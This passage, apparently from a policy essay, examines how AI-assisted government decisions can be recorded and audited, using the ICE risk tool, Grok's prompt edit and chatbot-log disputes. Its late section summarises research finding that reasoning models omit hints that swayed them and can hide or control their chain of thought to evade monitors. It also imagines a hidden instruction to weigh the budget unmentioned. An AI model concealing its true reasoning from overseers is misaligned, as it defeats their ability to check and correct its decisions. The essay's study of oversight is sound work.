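On the five tests, the new criterion did fairly well on specificity, since ICE had a points table, and it applied to later arrests. It failed on availability. The detainees had no notice of it, and the New York Civil Liberties Union got the data only by suing after ICE refused its freedom-of-information request, according to The Bronx Defenders' *Settlement Secures Right to Consideration of Release for People Arrested by ICE* (2022). The Department of Homeland Security, ICE's parent department, eventually confirmed the edit. ABA Journal's *ICE risk assessment tool now only recommends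 'detain'* quotes the department's explanation that the change aligned ICE with an executive order. Even if ICE's managers had every right to configure the tool, they may have used the wrong channel, like the head of policy who changes a threshold by telephone.

Judge Hellerstein reached a similar point through administrative law, under which an agency may change its policy but must acknowledge the change and give reasons. ICE's lawyers denied that any no-release policy existed. Data that Hausman had analysed for the plaintiffs showed that, among people whom the tool rated low on both flight risk and danger, the New York office had detained 53 per cent without bond before 6 June 2017 and 96 per cent afterwards. The data persuaded Hellerstein that the plaintiffs would probably prove that the policy existed and that it was unlawful, at least without public notice and comment.

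The injunction shows a practical use for dated versions. Hellerstein could forbid the New York office to apply any practice stricter than those in use before 6 June 2017 because the date of the change was known. But eight months later, an ICE official testified that the office was still using the altered tool and had not tried to identify which practices had become stricter. The office had added a worksheet for officers to record their reasons, but nobody was assigned to review it.

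A settlement in 2022 required ICE to consider each person for release. In March 2025 the detainees' lawyers returned to court with figures for January 2024 to February 2025, a period mostly before the second Trump administration. The New York office had released one person and offered bond to none, a detention rate of 99.8 per cent, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Reported* (2025). Hellerstein again ordered ICE to comply. The Bronx Defenders' *Federal Judge Orders ICE to Follow the Law* adds that he extended court monitoring by a day for each day of non-compliance. By then staff seem to have applied the criterion as much out of habit as because of the software, so restoring the old version of the tool might not have been enough.

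### Grok's system prompt

ICE's managers at least announced their change to staff. On 14 May 2025, someone at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, edited the system prompt of Grok, the chatbot that answers users on the social network X. Grok began replying to unrelated questions with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI said the next day that whoever made the edit had bypassed the company's required review and directed Grok to give a particular response on a political topic, but it did not name the person. It promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a public site for software code, prevent employees from changing them without review, and have staff monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

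The kind of access used to edit Grok would also allow informal influence over AI-assisted decisions, although Grok itself was not deciding anyone's claim. Users caught the edit only because its results were absurd. If an analyst's edit made shoulder injuries count for slightly less, no single decision letter would look strange.

Publishing prompts lets outsiders compare versions and ask about new lines, but the published prompt can be only part of what shapes a chatbot's answers. In July 2025, within two months of xAI publishing Grok's prompts, the chatbot posted antisemitic messages, some praising Hitler. Readers pointed to a line in the published prompt that encouraged politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. xAI later attributed the episode mainly to an update elsewhere in its code, which had given Grok further instructions.

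### When the supplier can change the model

An agency can lock its own prompt, but its supplier may still be able to alter the underlying model. That possibility became central to a dispute between the US Defense Department and Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. The department began using Claude in 2024, according to a court order reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). In September 2025 the department insisted on being able to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic said in a later court petition that it had agreed to drop every restriction except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*.

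In March 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The department cancelled its contracts with the company, started removing Claude from its systems and barred its other contractors from using Anthropic as a subcontractor, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

The government's supporters treat the issue as one of formal authority. Joel Thayer of the conservative think tank AFPI argued that a company may refuse the government's business, but cannot become part of military systems and keep a "private veto" over lawful operations. On 25 September 2026 a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk. The Associated Press' *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory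 Katsas, who wrote that the department reasonably feared Anthropic might alter Claude's design to stop it performing tasks the department considered authorised. The statute covers a risk that someone will "otherwise manipulate" a product. According to the majority, as quoted in Anthropic's petition, that includes arranging, operating or controlling it, whatever the motive.

Anthropic replies that the majority has turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that reaches practically every government contractor. It also argues that Hegseth skipped the notice and chance to respond that the statute requires, and that the designation retaliated against the company for its views on AI safety. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California accepted the retaliation argument in August, in a case about a parallel designation under a different law. Its *Order on Cross Motions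 for Summary Judgment* (2026) calls the government's record "slim".

Anthropic's two restrictions pass most of the five tests. They were in writing under the company's name, and the department knew about them before it objected. The majority was worried about a later change to the model, which written restrictions cannot rule out. Katsas's passage concerns what Anthropic might do, not something it had done. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that he had also worried at a hearing in May that the model was unpredictable. That concern would apply to any supplier's model.

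Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. The government urged the court to refuse on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*), and the case was still open that month. Most buyers of AI systems cannot blacklist a supplier, and few would want to. A benefits agency can get much of the protection it needs from a contract that fixes the model version, requires notice of any change and lets the agency test a new model before accepting it.

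### What public registers disclose

Some governments publish registers or inventories of the AI systems they use. To judge these measures, Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues (2026), in *Between Niti and Nyaya*, usefully distinguish procedural visibility from public contestability. A measure has procedural visibility if the state can use it to learn which systems are running, who is responsible for them and how they were reviewed. It has public contestability if an affected person can use it to learn that AI influenced a decision, challenge that decision and see it corrected. They cite a study which found that Canada's federal register provides visibility but not contestability.

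Their own work on North Carolina found much the same pattern. They interviewed nine members of the state's AI council and analysed 49 policy documents from 19 states. North Carolina's guidance directs agencies to notify people whom AI may affect, but expressly gives those people no enforceable right. This may change, because the state's July 2026 plan assigns owners and dates for the missing protections. The research covers only written rules, so it cannot show how often people would use a right to challenge if they had one.

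Visibility also seems more likely to last through political change. The US government has required agencies to list their AI uses since December 2020. A 2024 memorandum added notice to affected people, a way to opt out, human review and appeal. Its replacement in April 2025 kept the lists, appeal and human oversight but removed notice and the opt-out. People who can appeal but don't know that an AI system was involved have little reason to question its criteria.

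An entry of this kind would have been little help against the change to ICE's tool. It would have named the tool, its purpose and the responsible office, none of which changed between 4 and 6 June 2017. To reveal the edit, a register would need to include the criteria and their version history. A plain list still has some value, because a journalist or lawyer has to know that a tool exists before asking for its records.

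### Gaming, mercy and exceptions

People adapt to rules they know, as in Milgrom and Roberts's example of staff who polish their credentials at the expense of their work. This is a reason to keep some criteria secret, but how much harm this adaptation does depends on what the criterion measures. If the rule requires a surgeon's statement, Mr Halloran can satisfy it by obtaining one, which is what the agency should want. If the model gives weight to a stock phrase on the claim form, advisers will teach their clients the phrase, and the agency would do better to stop counting it. Secrecy also doesn't keep the threshold from the finance officer. Fraud checks are harder because publishing them helps people evade them. For these, an agency can deposit the rule with an outside reviewer, or commit to it cryptographically and disclose it later.

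Publishing a rule can also change the behaviour of people who have done nothing wrong. *Beyond Transparency*, by the political theorist Zeynep Pamuk, discusses a 2025 US programme that uses AI to search foreign students' social media posts for support for terrorist groups and revokes visas based on the results. If officials told students which phrases had led to revoked visas, students would avoid those phrases, and the programme would restrict speech further without anyone having justified the added restriction. Her example shows that disclosing a bad criterion can extend its effects, although keeping the phrases secret would not fix the programme.

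Defenders of informal discretion argue that people close to a case know things no rule anticipates. For example, a caseworker who knows that the local hospital takes three weeks to send scans may quietly hold a file until they arrive. Some evidence suggests that this kind of judgement matters. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, software scores reports of possible child maltreatment, and staff decide which to investigate. Pamuk cites research which found that racial disparities in the tool's predictions had less effect because staff distrusted its recommendations. Other researchers dispute this finding, and the tool's designers report that the tool reduced racial bias.

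ICE's officers also had discretion, but they mostly used it to detain people. While the tool could still recommend release, they overrode that recommendation well over half the time, but they almost never overrode a recommendation to detain. Hausman suggests that this might reflect their lack of independence from their superiors. People with discretion can be merciful when they are free to be, but if they do it informally, the next claimant has no way to ask for the same treatment. Ana Reyes could add a line allowing any caseworker to hold a file for thirty days, or depart from the recommendation, if they write down why. The drawback of this rule is that some kindnesses will still disappear, because a tired caseworker won't write the note or won't want her manager to read it.

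Writing discretion into a rule also gives people something new to press on. Once the threshold is fixed, the finance officer can move from asking about 55 to asking whether shoulder injuries "really" count as exceptional hardship. ICE tried something similar in court when, according to the NYCLU brief, it asked Hellerstein to drop the comparison with earlier practice and forbid only refusals without "individualized determinations". He called that wording "useless". An office can examine every person individually and still detain nearly all of them. An exception therefore needs a stated ground and a named approver. The organisation should also publish how often it grants exceptions. ICE's detention rate exposed its policy when no written text did, although a rate cannot show which individual refusals were wrong.

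### Whether the public can use what it is told

Pamuk's wider criticism is that disclosure can move power to experts rather than to the public. An explanation of which changes would have reversed a decision tells a person what to do but not whether the system is justified. When the disclosure is technical, most people cannot interpret a model's parameters or the simplified models that specialists build to explain them. They come to rely on unelected intermediaries, who often work for the companies that design the tools and can be selective. Allegheny County published a great deal about its tool and invited outside evaluations, but experts then disagreed about whether the tool was biased, and no public process settled the question.

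Pamuk wants officials to give what she calls a system-level justification, explaining in public why they set the system up, what they chose to optimise, which errors they preferred to risk and who gained or lost. Her best example is the formula the UK government used to assign school-leaving grades in 2020, when the pandemic cancelled exams. Almost 40 per cent of students received lower grades than they expected, and good students at large state schools fared worst. Once officials explained that they aimed to limit grade inflation and how this aim shaped the formula, people could connect that choice to the results. Protests followed, and two senior officials resigned. The formula was properly authorised and, on her account, broke no law, so the public can reject even lawful criteria. She accepts that her approach needs an attentive public and some means of penalising officials.

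Busuioc, Curtin and Almada (2022), in *Reclaiming transparency*, are more suspicious of explanations, because the body under scrutiny decides what goes into them. They prefer the release of original documents and data, which officials have less opportunity to manipulate. Ordinary citizens need not understand everything themselves if lawyers, journalists and campaign groups can examine the material and raise the alarm. The ICE litigation supports their suspicion of explanations, since the agency said it had no such policy and its data showed otherwise. It also supports Pamuk's warning about dependence, because the detainees needed two legal organisations and a separate lawsuit to obtain the data, and a political scientist to analyse it.

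The two positions conflict less over prompts and thresholds than over a model's inner workings. A justification is easier to test when the documents are public, and the documents are easier to read when an official has to explain the choices in them. Mr Halloran can read the 16-hour rule and decide whether the agency followed it. But he would need the agency's data, and someone able to analyse it, to learn whether version 4 refuses roofers more often than office clerks with similar injuries.

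## Preserved records

Mr Halloran can learn from a published criterion how the agency should have decided his claim, but he or the tribunal needs a record made at the time and then kept to learn how the agency actually decided it.

Most systems keep some kind of log, but often for a narrower purpose than judging decisions. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (Solozobov, 2026) distinguishes replaying a decision from judging it. An engineer replays a decision by giving the same model the same inputs and getting the same output. To judge it, a reviewer has to ask whether the model suited the task, whether it had the right documents and whether anyone had grounds to override it. If the agency replayed Mr Halloran's claim and got 62 again, the surgeon's scan would still be missing.

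An outsider who wanted to reconstruct his refusal would need at least the following.

| What to preserve | What a reviewer could check with it |
|---|---|
| Every input, including documents the system received but did not use | Whether the surgeon's scan ever reached the system |
| The full prompt, with its version number and editor | Whether the words "and against" were still in it that day |
| The model version, threshold and other settings | Whether the vendor's update moved him from 58 to 62 |
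| Every output, including discarded ones | Whether an earlier run recommended paying him |
| What the decision officer had on screen, and for how long | Whether she opened the medical evidence or only the covering note |
| Contacts with anyone else about the case or the settings | Whether the finance officer had asked for a different threshold |
| The reasons, written when she decided | Whether they match the criterion then in force |
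| Later changes to any of this, with dates and names | Whether someone improved the file after he appealed |

Solozobov's list has six groups of data: the context of the decision, its logic, its boundary with other systems, signs of its quality, any human override, and times. He compared four kinds of system with his list on paper, without testing working systems. A rule engine, which applies fixed written rules, can fully supply five of the six groups, while AI agents that hand tasks to one another can fully supply none. He concedes that the data cannot show whether someone thought about an override or made it as a formality. The list also has no group for messages between people, so an agency could complete it and still have no record of the finance officer's question.

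Seck (2026), in *Governed Reasoning for Institutional AI*, argues that an institution should record each step of an AI system's reasoning as it occurs, because a trail assembled from logs afterwards is only indirect evidence of how the system reached its answer. There is often little left to assemble, because some tools do not save prompts and outputs by default and others overwrite them when the user tries again, as National Law Review's *Preserving AI-Generated ESI in Anticipation of Litigation* (2026) warns.

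### Why discarded runs matter

A language model can give different answers to the same question, because the software usually picks each word partly at random. Suppose that one run in five on Mr Halloran's file recommends refusal and the other four recommend payment. A service manager who wants a refusal can simply run the file again. The chance that ten independent runs all recommend payment is 0.8 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 0.107. The chance of getting at least one refusal is therefore

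1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89, or 89 per cent.

The manager keeps that run and closes the others. The decision officer then receives a genuine output from the approved model, produced with the approved prompt and threshold. A log of that run alone would be accurate but would mislead her about what the model usually recommends. If she saw all ten runs, she would probably find about two refusals and eight recommendations to pay.

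More generally, if the wanted answer comes up with probability *p*, *n* independent runs produce it at least once with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. An answer that comes up once in twenty runs on average has a 40 per cent chance of appearing in ten runs and a 92 per cent chance in fifty. Real runs may not be independent. If the engineer has turned the randomness down, the same prompt will give nearly the same answer each time, and the manager would have to reword the prompt. Rewording can also produce the wanted answer in fewer runs, because it can raise *p*.

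Banning reruns would be clumsy, because people also rerun a file for good reasons, such as when the first output stopped halfway or someone attached the wrong document. The agency could instead fix the number of runs in advance and take the majority answer. With eleven runs, an answer that comes up one time in five would win a majority only about 1 per cent of the time. But an auditor can check that the agency followed this rule only if the system numbers every run and staff cannot delete any. Even then, the manager could experiment on a private account and bring back whichever wording worked.

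### Reasons given at the time

US administrative law has long dealt with officials who improve the file after a decision. Under *SEC v. Chenery Corp.* (1943), a court judges an agency's action on the grounds the agency gave for it. In *Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971), the Supreme Court considered the transport secretary's approval of a motorway through a Memphis park. He had published no findings, so the lower courts had relied on statements that officials prepared for the lawsuit. The Court rejected these as after-the-fact reasons and sent the case back for review on the full administrative record. It added that the judge could question officials if that record did not explain the decision.

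This bar is more useful now that anyone can get a fluent justification for any result in a few seconds. Raw Story's *'Reword this without sound like we broke the law'* (2026) describes an investigation by the news site Transformer into Kingsland, Georgia, which had passed an ordinance on data centres without a public hearing. Chat logs show the city manager asking ChatGPT to reword a text so that it did not sound as though the city had broken the law. The federal doctrine does not bind a city council, but the logs illustrate what it guards against. Someone who read only the reworded text could not have known what the manager had asked for.

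The bar works better against late reasons than against false ones. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross had said he was adding a citizenship question to the census because the Justice Department wanted the data to enforce voting rights. Internal documents showed that he had wanted the question since early in his tenure and that his staff had looked for a department to request it. The Supreme Court called the stated reason contrived. Ross had given it before the lawsuit and in the proper form, and the challengers could expose it only with documents the government had left out of its first record. Courts seldom allow this kind of search. They normally presume that the agency's file is complete and require strong evidence of bad faith before they question officials about their reasoning. Judge McMahon's order to look beyond the 27 documents in the humanities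 case was therefore unusual.

### Contacts with one side

A complete file also has to include conversations. In formal US hearings, where an agency must decide on the record, 5 U.S.C. 557(d) restricts *ex parte* contacts, meaning communications about the merits that are made off the public record and without notice to the other parties. The text, in the Office of the Federal Register's *Administrative Procedure Act*, forbids interested people outside the agency from making such contacts with anyone likely to take part in the decision, and forbids those officials from inviting them. An official who receives one anyway must put it on the public record, along with a memorandum of anything said aloud and of any reply. The agency can also require a party who broke the rule to explain why it should not lose its case.

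The duty to write a memorandum is the most valuable part for AI-assisted decisions, because software logs don't record remarks made in a corridor. But the prohibition covers only people outside the agency. The rule could apply if the vendor had a stake in Mr Halloran's claim and phoned the decision officer about it, but not if the call came from the agency's own finance officer, who is the more likely caller. Section 557 also does not apply to the many agency decisions that involve no formal hearing.

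Judges have disagreed about how far to extend such duties to rulemaking, in which an agency writes a general rule after inviting public comment. *Ex Parte Communications in Informal Rulemaking Proceedings* (Nathanson, 1977) summarises the strict view from *Home Box Office v. FCC* that, once an agency has announced a proposed rule, its officials should not discuss the merits privately with interested people and should put any written communication in the public file.

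Four years later, in *Sierra Club v. Costle* (1981), the same appeals court, the D.C. Circuit, took a more relaxed view of contacts within the government. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had set pollution limits for new coal-fired power stations after a meeting with White House officials that it never entered in the docket, the public file for the rule. The Clean Air Act required the docket to include the data and methods behind the proposal, the public's comments and an explanation of major changes, according to vLex's *American Petroleum Institute v. Costle*. The court agreed that the EPA had to file summaries of important conversations. But it excused this omission because the rule still needed factual support in the docket, and the judges thought that requirement protected the process well enough (Environmental Law Reporter, 1981). The court's reasoning also covered contacts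 with the President.

The weakness in this reasoning is that one file can often support several outcomes. The judges themselves acknowledged that a president might privately push an agency towards a result that the record supports but that the agency would not otherwise have chosen. This is the most ordinary form of informal influence. The finance officer's threshold of 55 may be as easy to defend on paper as 60. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress, read the Clean Air Act in a similar way, finding no sign that Congress meant to let people trace the origin of every change in a final rule.

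The case for keeping a record is stronger for an individual claim than for general policy. The judges in *Sierra Club* suggested that due process might require officials to docket even a president's conversations about the outcome of a dispute between particular parties. Mr Halloran's claim is much closer to that kind of dispute than to a national pollution standard. Elections hold a president accountable for general policy, but they don't provide that check on a decision about one roofer's shoulder.

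### How long to keep the logs

The EU's AI Act sets minimum requirements for logs in systems it classes as high-risk, which include those that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits and those that employers use to select staff. Under Article 12, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its life, so that people can identify risks and monitor how it works. Article 19 requires the provider, usually the company that built the system, to keep these logs for as long as suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Article 26 sets the same minimum for the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. Other laws, especially on data protection, can change the period.

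None of these duties apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the uses listed in the Act, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus took effect six days earlier and postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices, they start on 2 August 2028.

Even when they start, the duties will secure only part of the record in the table above. The Act lists specific contents for the logs of remote biometric identification systems, which recognise people at a distance, but has no such list for a benefits system. The provider and the deployer must each keep only the logs they control. If the logs are on the vendor's servers and the contract gives the agency no access, the agency may have little to keep. An email from the finance officer is not an automatic log, so the logging duties would not cover it.

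Six months is also short for people who want to challenge a decision. The US government disclosed ChatGPT's part in the humanities cancellations more than nine months after the letters went out. The grantees had sued within weeks, which obliged the government to preserve evidence, but someone without a lawyer may take nine months just to discover that there is something to ask for. However, Mr Halloran's log contains his medical history, which someone could misuse or leak for as long as it is stored. A sensible agency would keep the record until his deadline for challenging the decision, and suspend its deletion if he does challenge it.

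### Whether officials' chatbot histories are public records

The first difficulty in preserving officials' exchanges with a general chatbot is whether the law counts them as records. The US National Archives addressed this in a memo, *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*, which Graham (2026), in *National Archives says agencies’ AI use does not automatically create federal records*, dates to 21 August 2026. Using an AI platform does not by itself create a federal record. Whether there is a record depends on what staff do with the material, such as relying on it in a decision, circulating it or saving it in an agency system. Prompts are likely to be records if staff save them in an agency system and then share them or use them for more than personal convenience. Rough notes and preliminary drafts that nobody circulates may not be records.

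The distinction between records and drafts is ordinary for paper but fits repeated prompting badly. Suppose a federal caseworker runs a case through an AI tool ten times in her browser and pastes one answer into the case file. The pasted answer is a record, but the other nine look like uncirculated drafts, even though they are the only evidence that she kept prompting to get the result she wanted. Even if they count as records, they may be what the memo calls intermediary records, which an agency may destroy once it has created the next record in the series. The memo also notes that some products let each user turn the audit trail on or off.

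Ramzanali and Mullins (2026) object in *Federal Employees’ AI Prompts Are Records … in Narrow Circumstances* that agencies which fail to create records of their AI use insulate their decisions from oversight. The Archives could answer that keeping every spelling query would cost a lot and make the important exchanges hard to find. But an agency can separate important exchanges from trivial ones by how they were used, and keep everything from a session that contributed to a decision about a person. The US Army has already gone further. According to ExecutiveGov, an Army memo requires the owners of AI applications to capture and manage all user interactions, including prompts.

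The public may not be able to see these records. *Are ChatGPT Records Subject to FOIA?*, in the National Law Review, reports that no federal appeals court had decided how the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) applies to chatbot histories, though the campaign group Democracy Forward had sued for some in 2025. To decide whether material is an agency record, courts ask whether the agency created or obtained it and controls it. In an earlier case, the federal appeals court in Washington held that browser histories were not agency records, partly because employees largely decided whether to keep or delete them. If courts apply this reasoning to chatbots, an agency could keep its staff's prompts from being disclosed under FOIA by letting staff decide whether to keep them.

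State laws have produced very different results. In 2025 two public broadcasters in Washington State, Cascade PBS and KNKX, asked nearly a dozen cities for two years of ChatGPT logs and received thousands of pages (HeraldNet, *Everett officials, among others in WA, using ChatGPT for government work*, 2025). Most of the logs showed mundane tasks, such as fixing spreadsheets and softening emails. State guidance calls for labels on AI-generated documents, but none of the records the reporters reviewed had one. Some logs end with employees asking ChatGPT how to export their history, which suggests that cities relied on staff to hand over their own chats (OPB, *Washington city officials are using ChatGPT for government work*, 2025). Logs also turned up in Seattle, although the city had not authorised ChatGPT (KNKX, *Mayor Wilson pumps the brakes on Seattle AI chatbot adoption*, 2026).

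An exchange from the city of Bellingham is close to a textbook case of informal influence. An employee asked ChatGPT for contract requirements that would "favor" one software company, and for a requirement that would "exclude" a competitor "without explicitly saying so". The contract was worth $2.7 million. KNKX (2026) reported that the city opened an independent investigation after reporters published the messages. A requirement written this way can look neutral and might pass all five tests for a criterion. A reviewer with every finished document from the tender could miss its purpose, which was plain only in the prompt.

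In Pennsylvania, the public broadcaster WITF asked more than two dozen state agencies for ChatGPT logs. Governor Josh Shapiro's office refused, arguing that the chats were personal working papers and internal deliberation before a decision. In February 2026 the state's independent Office of Open Records largely agreed, according to WVIA's *Public access to Pennsylvania officials' AI conversations may be limited* (2026). Shapiro's policy lets staff use generative AI only for drafts that a person then reviews. This requirement also strengthens the argument for secrecy, because it makes nearly every chat part of a draft. A lawyer for the state's newspaper association stressed that each chat is still presumed public until the agency proves an exemption.

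The same dispute has reached the White House. Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, two senior Democrats in Congress, told it in a letter of 28 October 2026 to preserve every chatbot prompt and answer from the President and his staff. *TIME* had reported that Donald Trump spent hours questioning Grok in a meeting with Elon Musk, and asked how Venezuelans would react if US forces captured President Nicolás Maduro. US forces captured him weeks later. IBTimes UK's *Democrats Demand Trump's Grok Chats* reports that the letter asks for a description of any chatbot use in the presence of outsiders such as Musk. The Korea Times' *Does White House ask AI to decide policy?* (2026) points out that no evidence has emerged that Grok determined the operation. Without the log, it would be hard to establish what effect Grok had.

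The White House replied that it preserves all records the law requires, but what the law requires is in dispute. In a memo, the Justice Department had declared the Presidential Records Act unconstitutional and said that Trump no longer had to comply with it. DRG News (2026) reported that American Oversight and the American Historical Association sued over the memo in April 2026.

### Off-channel communication

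Officials can avoid leaving a record by communicating outside recorded channels. A well-known recent European case concerns text messages exchanged between Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, and Albert Bourla, the head of Pfizer, while the EU was buying Covid-19 vaccines. In 2021 both described their contacts to *The New York Times*, and its reporter Matina Stevi later asked the Commission for the messages. The Commission replied that it held no such documents.

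The EU's General Court annulled that refusal on 14 May 2025 in *Stevi and The New York Times v Commission*. When an EU institution denies having a document, the court normally presumes that the denial is true. The newspaper had rebutted the presumption with the interviews, which were consistent evidence that the messages had existed. The Commission then had to explain credibly why it could not find them. It had not specified where it searched, whether the messages had been deleted deliberately or automatically, or whether von der Leyen had changed phones. The Commission had also argued that it registers only messages with important or lasting content, but it gave no plausible reason why texts about vaccine purchases lacked such content.

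The General Court made the institution account for its own search for the texts. This was more demanding of the institution than the approach in the humanities case, where the plaintiffs had to prove why the officials' Signal messages had vanished. But even if a court orders an explanation, it may be unable to recover the texts. The newspaper also succeeded largely because two prominent people had talked to the press about their messages, which a finance officer is unlikely to do.

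Prevention therefore matters more than litigation. US officials may use apps such as Signal for government business if their agencies preserve the messages. The National Archives' *Recordkeeping Requirements for Records Created on Third-Party Messaging Applications* lets agencies choose between software that captures everything and a procedure in which users decide whether to keep each message. The second option is cheaper and more private, but it lets the people whose influence the messages might reveal choose what to keep.

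### How people behave when they know of the record

A fuller record can also change what people are willing to say. The Federal Open Market Committee, which sets US interest rates, provides unusually good evidence. Its staff taped meetings to help write the minutes, and most members believed nobody kept the recordings. In October 1993 members learned that the staff had kept typed transcripts going back years, and the committee soon agreed to publish them after a five-year delay. Researchers can therefore compare what members said before and after they learned that verbatim records were kept.

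In *The FOMC: Preferences, Voting, and Consensus* (2005), Ellen Meade used meeting transcripts to show that, in discussion, members disagreed about 30 per cent of the time with the interest rate proposed by chairman Alan Greenspan. The dissent rate in official votes was only 7.5 per cent, so a reviewer with only the votes would have missed most of the disagreement.

Meade and David Stasavage then coded what each member said about Greenspan's proposals between 1989 and 1997. In *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* (2008), they report that members became less willing to voice disagreement after 1993. The weakness of a simple before-and-after comparison is that the economy and the membership also changed.

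The economists Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat addressed part of this problem in *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* (2018). They used software to sort members' words from the 149 meetings Greenspan chaired into 40 topics. They expected newcomers to react more to publication than veterans because newcomers have a reputation to build, so they compared how the two groups changed, which removes anything that affected both equally. After 1993, newcomers covered more topics and cited more figures when they described the economy, a sign of better preparation. When the committee discussed what to do, newcomers took less part in debate and kept closer to Greenspan's themes. Hansen and his colleagues also measured whose topics other members later took up. Newcomers gained influence by this measure, so the economists concluded that the benefit of preparation outweighed the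 loss from conformity.

The same trade-off seems plausible in a benefits office, although caseworkers, unlike central bankers, do not expect historians to read their notes. A caseworker who knows that her team leader can read everything may write better reasons and disagree less often. The five-year delay did not prevent this effect at the Federal Reserve, so delay alone is probably not enough. The agency could also seal the records from the caseworker's managers and the public, and open them only to a tribunal or auditor when someone challenges the decision. This would answer part of Pennsylvania's objection about internal deliberation, which is an argument against publishing the chats, not against keeping them.

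### Whether a model's stated reasons are reliable

AI systems can generate their own reasons, which an agency may be tempted to file as the explanation of a decision. Many current models write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. In July 2025, 41 researchers published a joint paper describing this text as a new and fragile opportunity for AI safety, because people can read it to catch misbehaviour (Galetti, 2026, *US and China should wake up about working together on AI regulation*). An agency might likewise hope to read it to see why Mr Halloran scored 62.

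*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, an Anthropic paper from the same year, gives reason for caution about relying on a model's written reasoning. Yanda Chen and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a particular answer. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25 per cent of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39 per cent. Informal influence could go unrecorded in the same way if, for example, someone adds a line about the agency's budget to the prompt and the model follows it but gives only medical reasons.

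Those models are old now, and later work has concentrated on whether a model can change its visible reasoning on request. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported reassuring results from tests that gave 13 models more than 13,000 tasks with instructions such as to avoid a certain word while reasoning. The models followed these instructions between 0.1 and 15.4 per cent of the time, according to Business Standard's *Future AI models may lie to appear safe in tests*.

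That reassurance lasted only months, as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra followed such instructions in 60.9 per cent of cases when its reasoning ran to between 750 and 1,250 tokens, the short pieces of text that models process. Two earlier OpenAI models followed them in 16.1 and 1.7 per cent of cases, Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* reports. Another OpenAI study, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as developers scale them up, though its measures are imperfect proxies.

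The UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body, reached a similar view on 2 December 2026. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that let people catch a misbehaving model are weakening, some faster than they had expected. One test had models solve mathematics problems without writing any reasoning. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while earlier models managed only problems that would take about six, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Recent models were also better at omitting specified content when researchers told them to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

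Results from mathematics problems may not apply to disability claims. The tests of omission relied on explicit instructions, so they don't show how often models hide things unprompted. But a model that writes down no reasoning may well be able to make an assessment that takes a caseworker twenty minutes. Anyone with access to the prompt can also give explicit instructions. An analyst could tell the model to weigh the budget and never mention it. In that case the preserved prompt would be the best evidence, because the model's reasoning might not mention the instruction.

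The agency should keep the model's written reasoning because it sometimes reveals a problem, but a reviewer should check it before relying on it. To do this, the reviewer can run the same case many times with the suspect line in the prompt and many times without it. If refusals fall from sixteen in twenty to five in twenty when the line is removed, the line affected the decisions, whatever reasons appear in the record. This test is possible only if the agency has kept the inputs and settings and can still run the old version of the model.

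### Auditing what a retrieval system left out

Niu worries about documents that retrieval software ranks too low to reach the model. The same kind of test can uncover the effect of leaving them out. A hypothetical audit of Mr Halloran's file shows how an auditor could find these documents.

The agency's post room keeps a register of what arrives, and it lists twelve medical documents for him. The retrieval software has only eleven because text recognition failed on the surgeon's scan. It ranked those eleven and passed the top five to the model, which cited three in its summary. The auditor starts from the register because checking the summary's three citations could confirm their accuracy but would not reveal relevant documents the model never received. She reads all twelve documents without knowing their ranks and marks five as relevant to his capacity for work. The model received three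 of those five, so the system's recall, the share of relevant documents it found, was 60 per cent.

The two documents were missing for different reasons. The scan never entered the system because of a fault in the contractor's data feed. The physiotherapist's report ranked seventh, and somebody had set the cut-off at five. The auditor now runs the claim twenty times with the original documents and twenty times with the missing two added. If the recommendations barely change, the omissions were careless but probably harmless to Mr Halloran. If most refusals turn into recommendations to pay, he has a strong case for a new decision.

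Nobody can read every file this closely, so the auditor would check the whole caseload by taking a random sample of the documents the software left out. Lawyers use a similar check, called an elusion test, when they search large collections of documents for lawsuits. If she reads 300 and finds none that is relevant, the true share of relevant documents is probably below 1 per cent, because at 1 per cent a sample of 300 would contain none only about one time in twenty. But if the software left out 40,000 documents last year, nearly 400 of them could still be relevant. The sample also misses everything that never entered the system, like the surgeon's scan, so she also needs a register that the retrieval software does not control.

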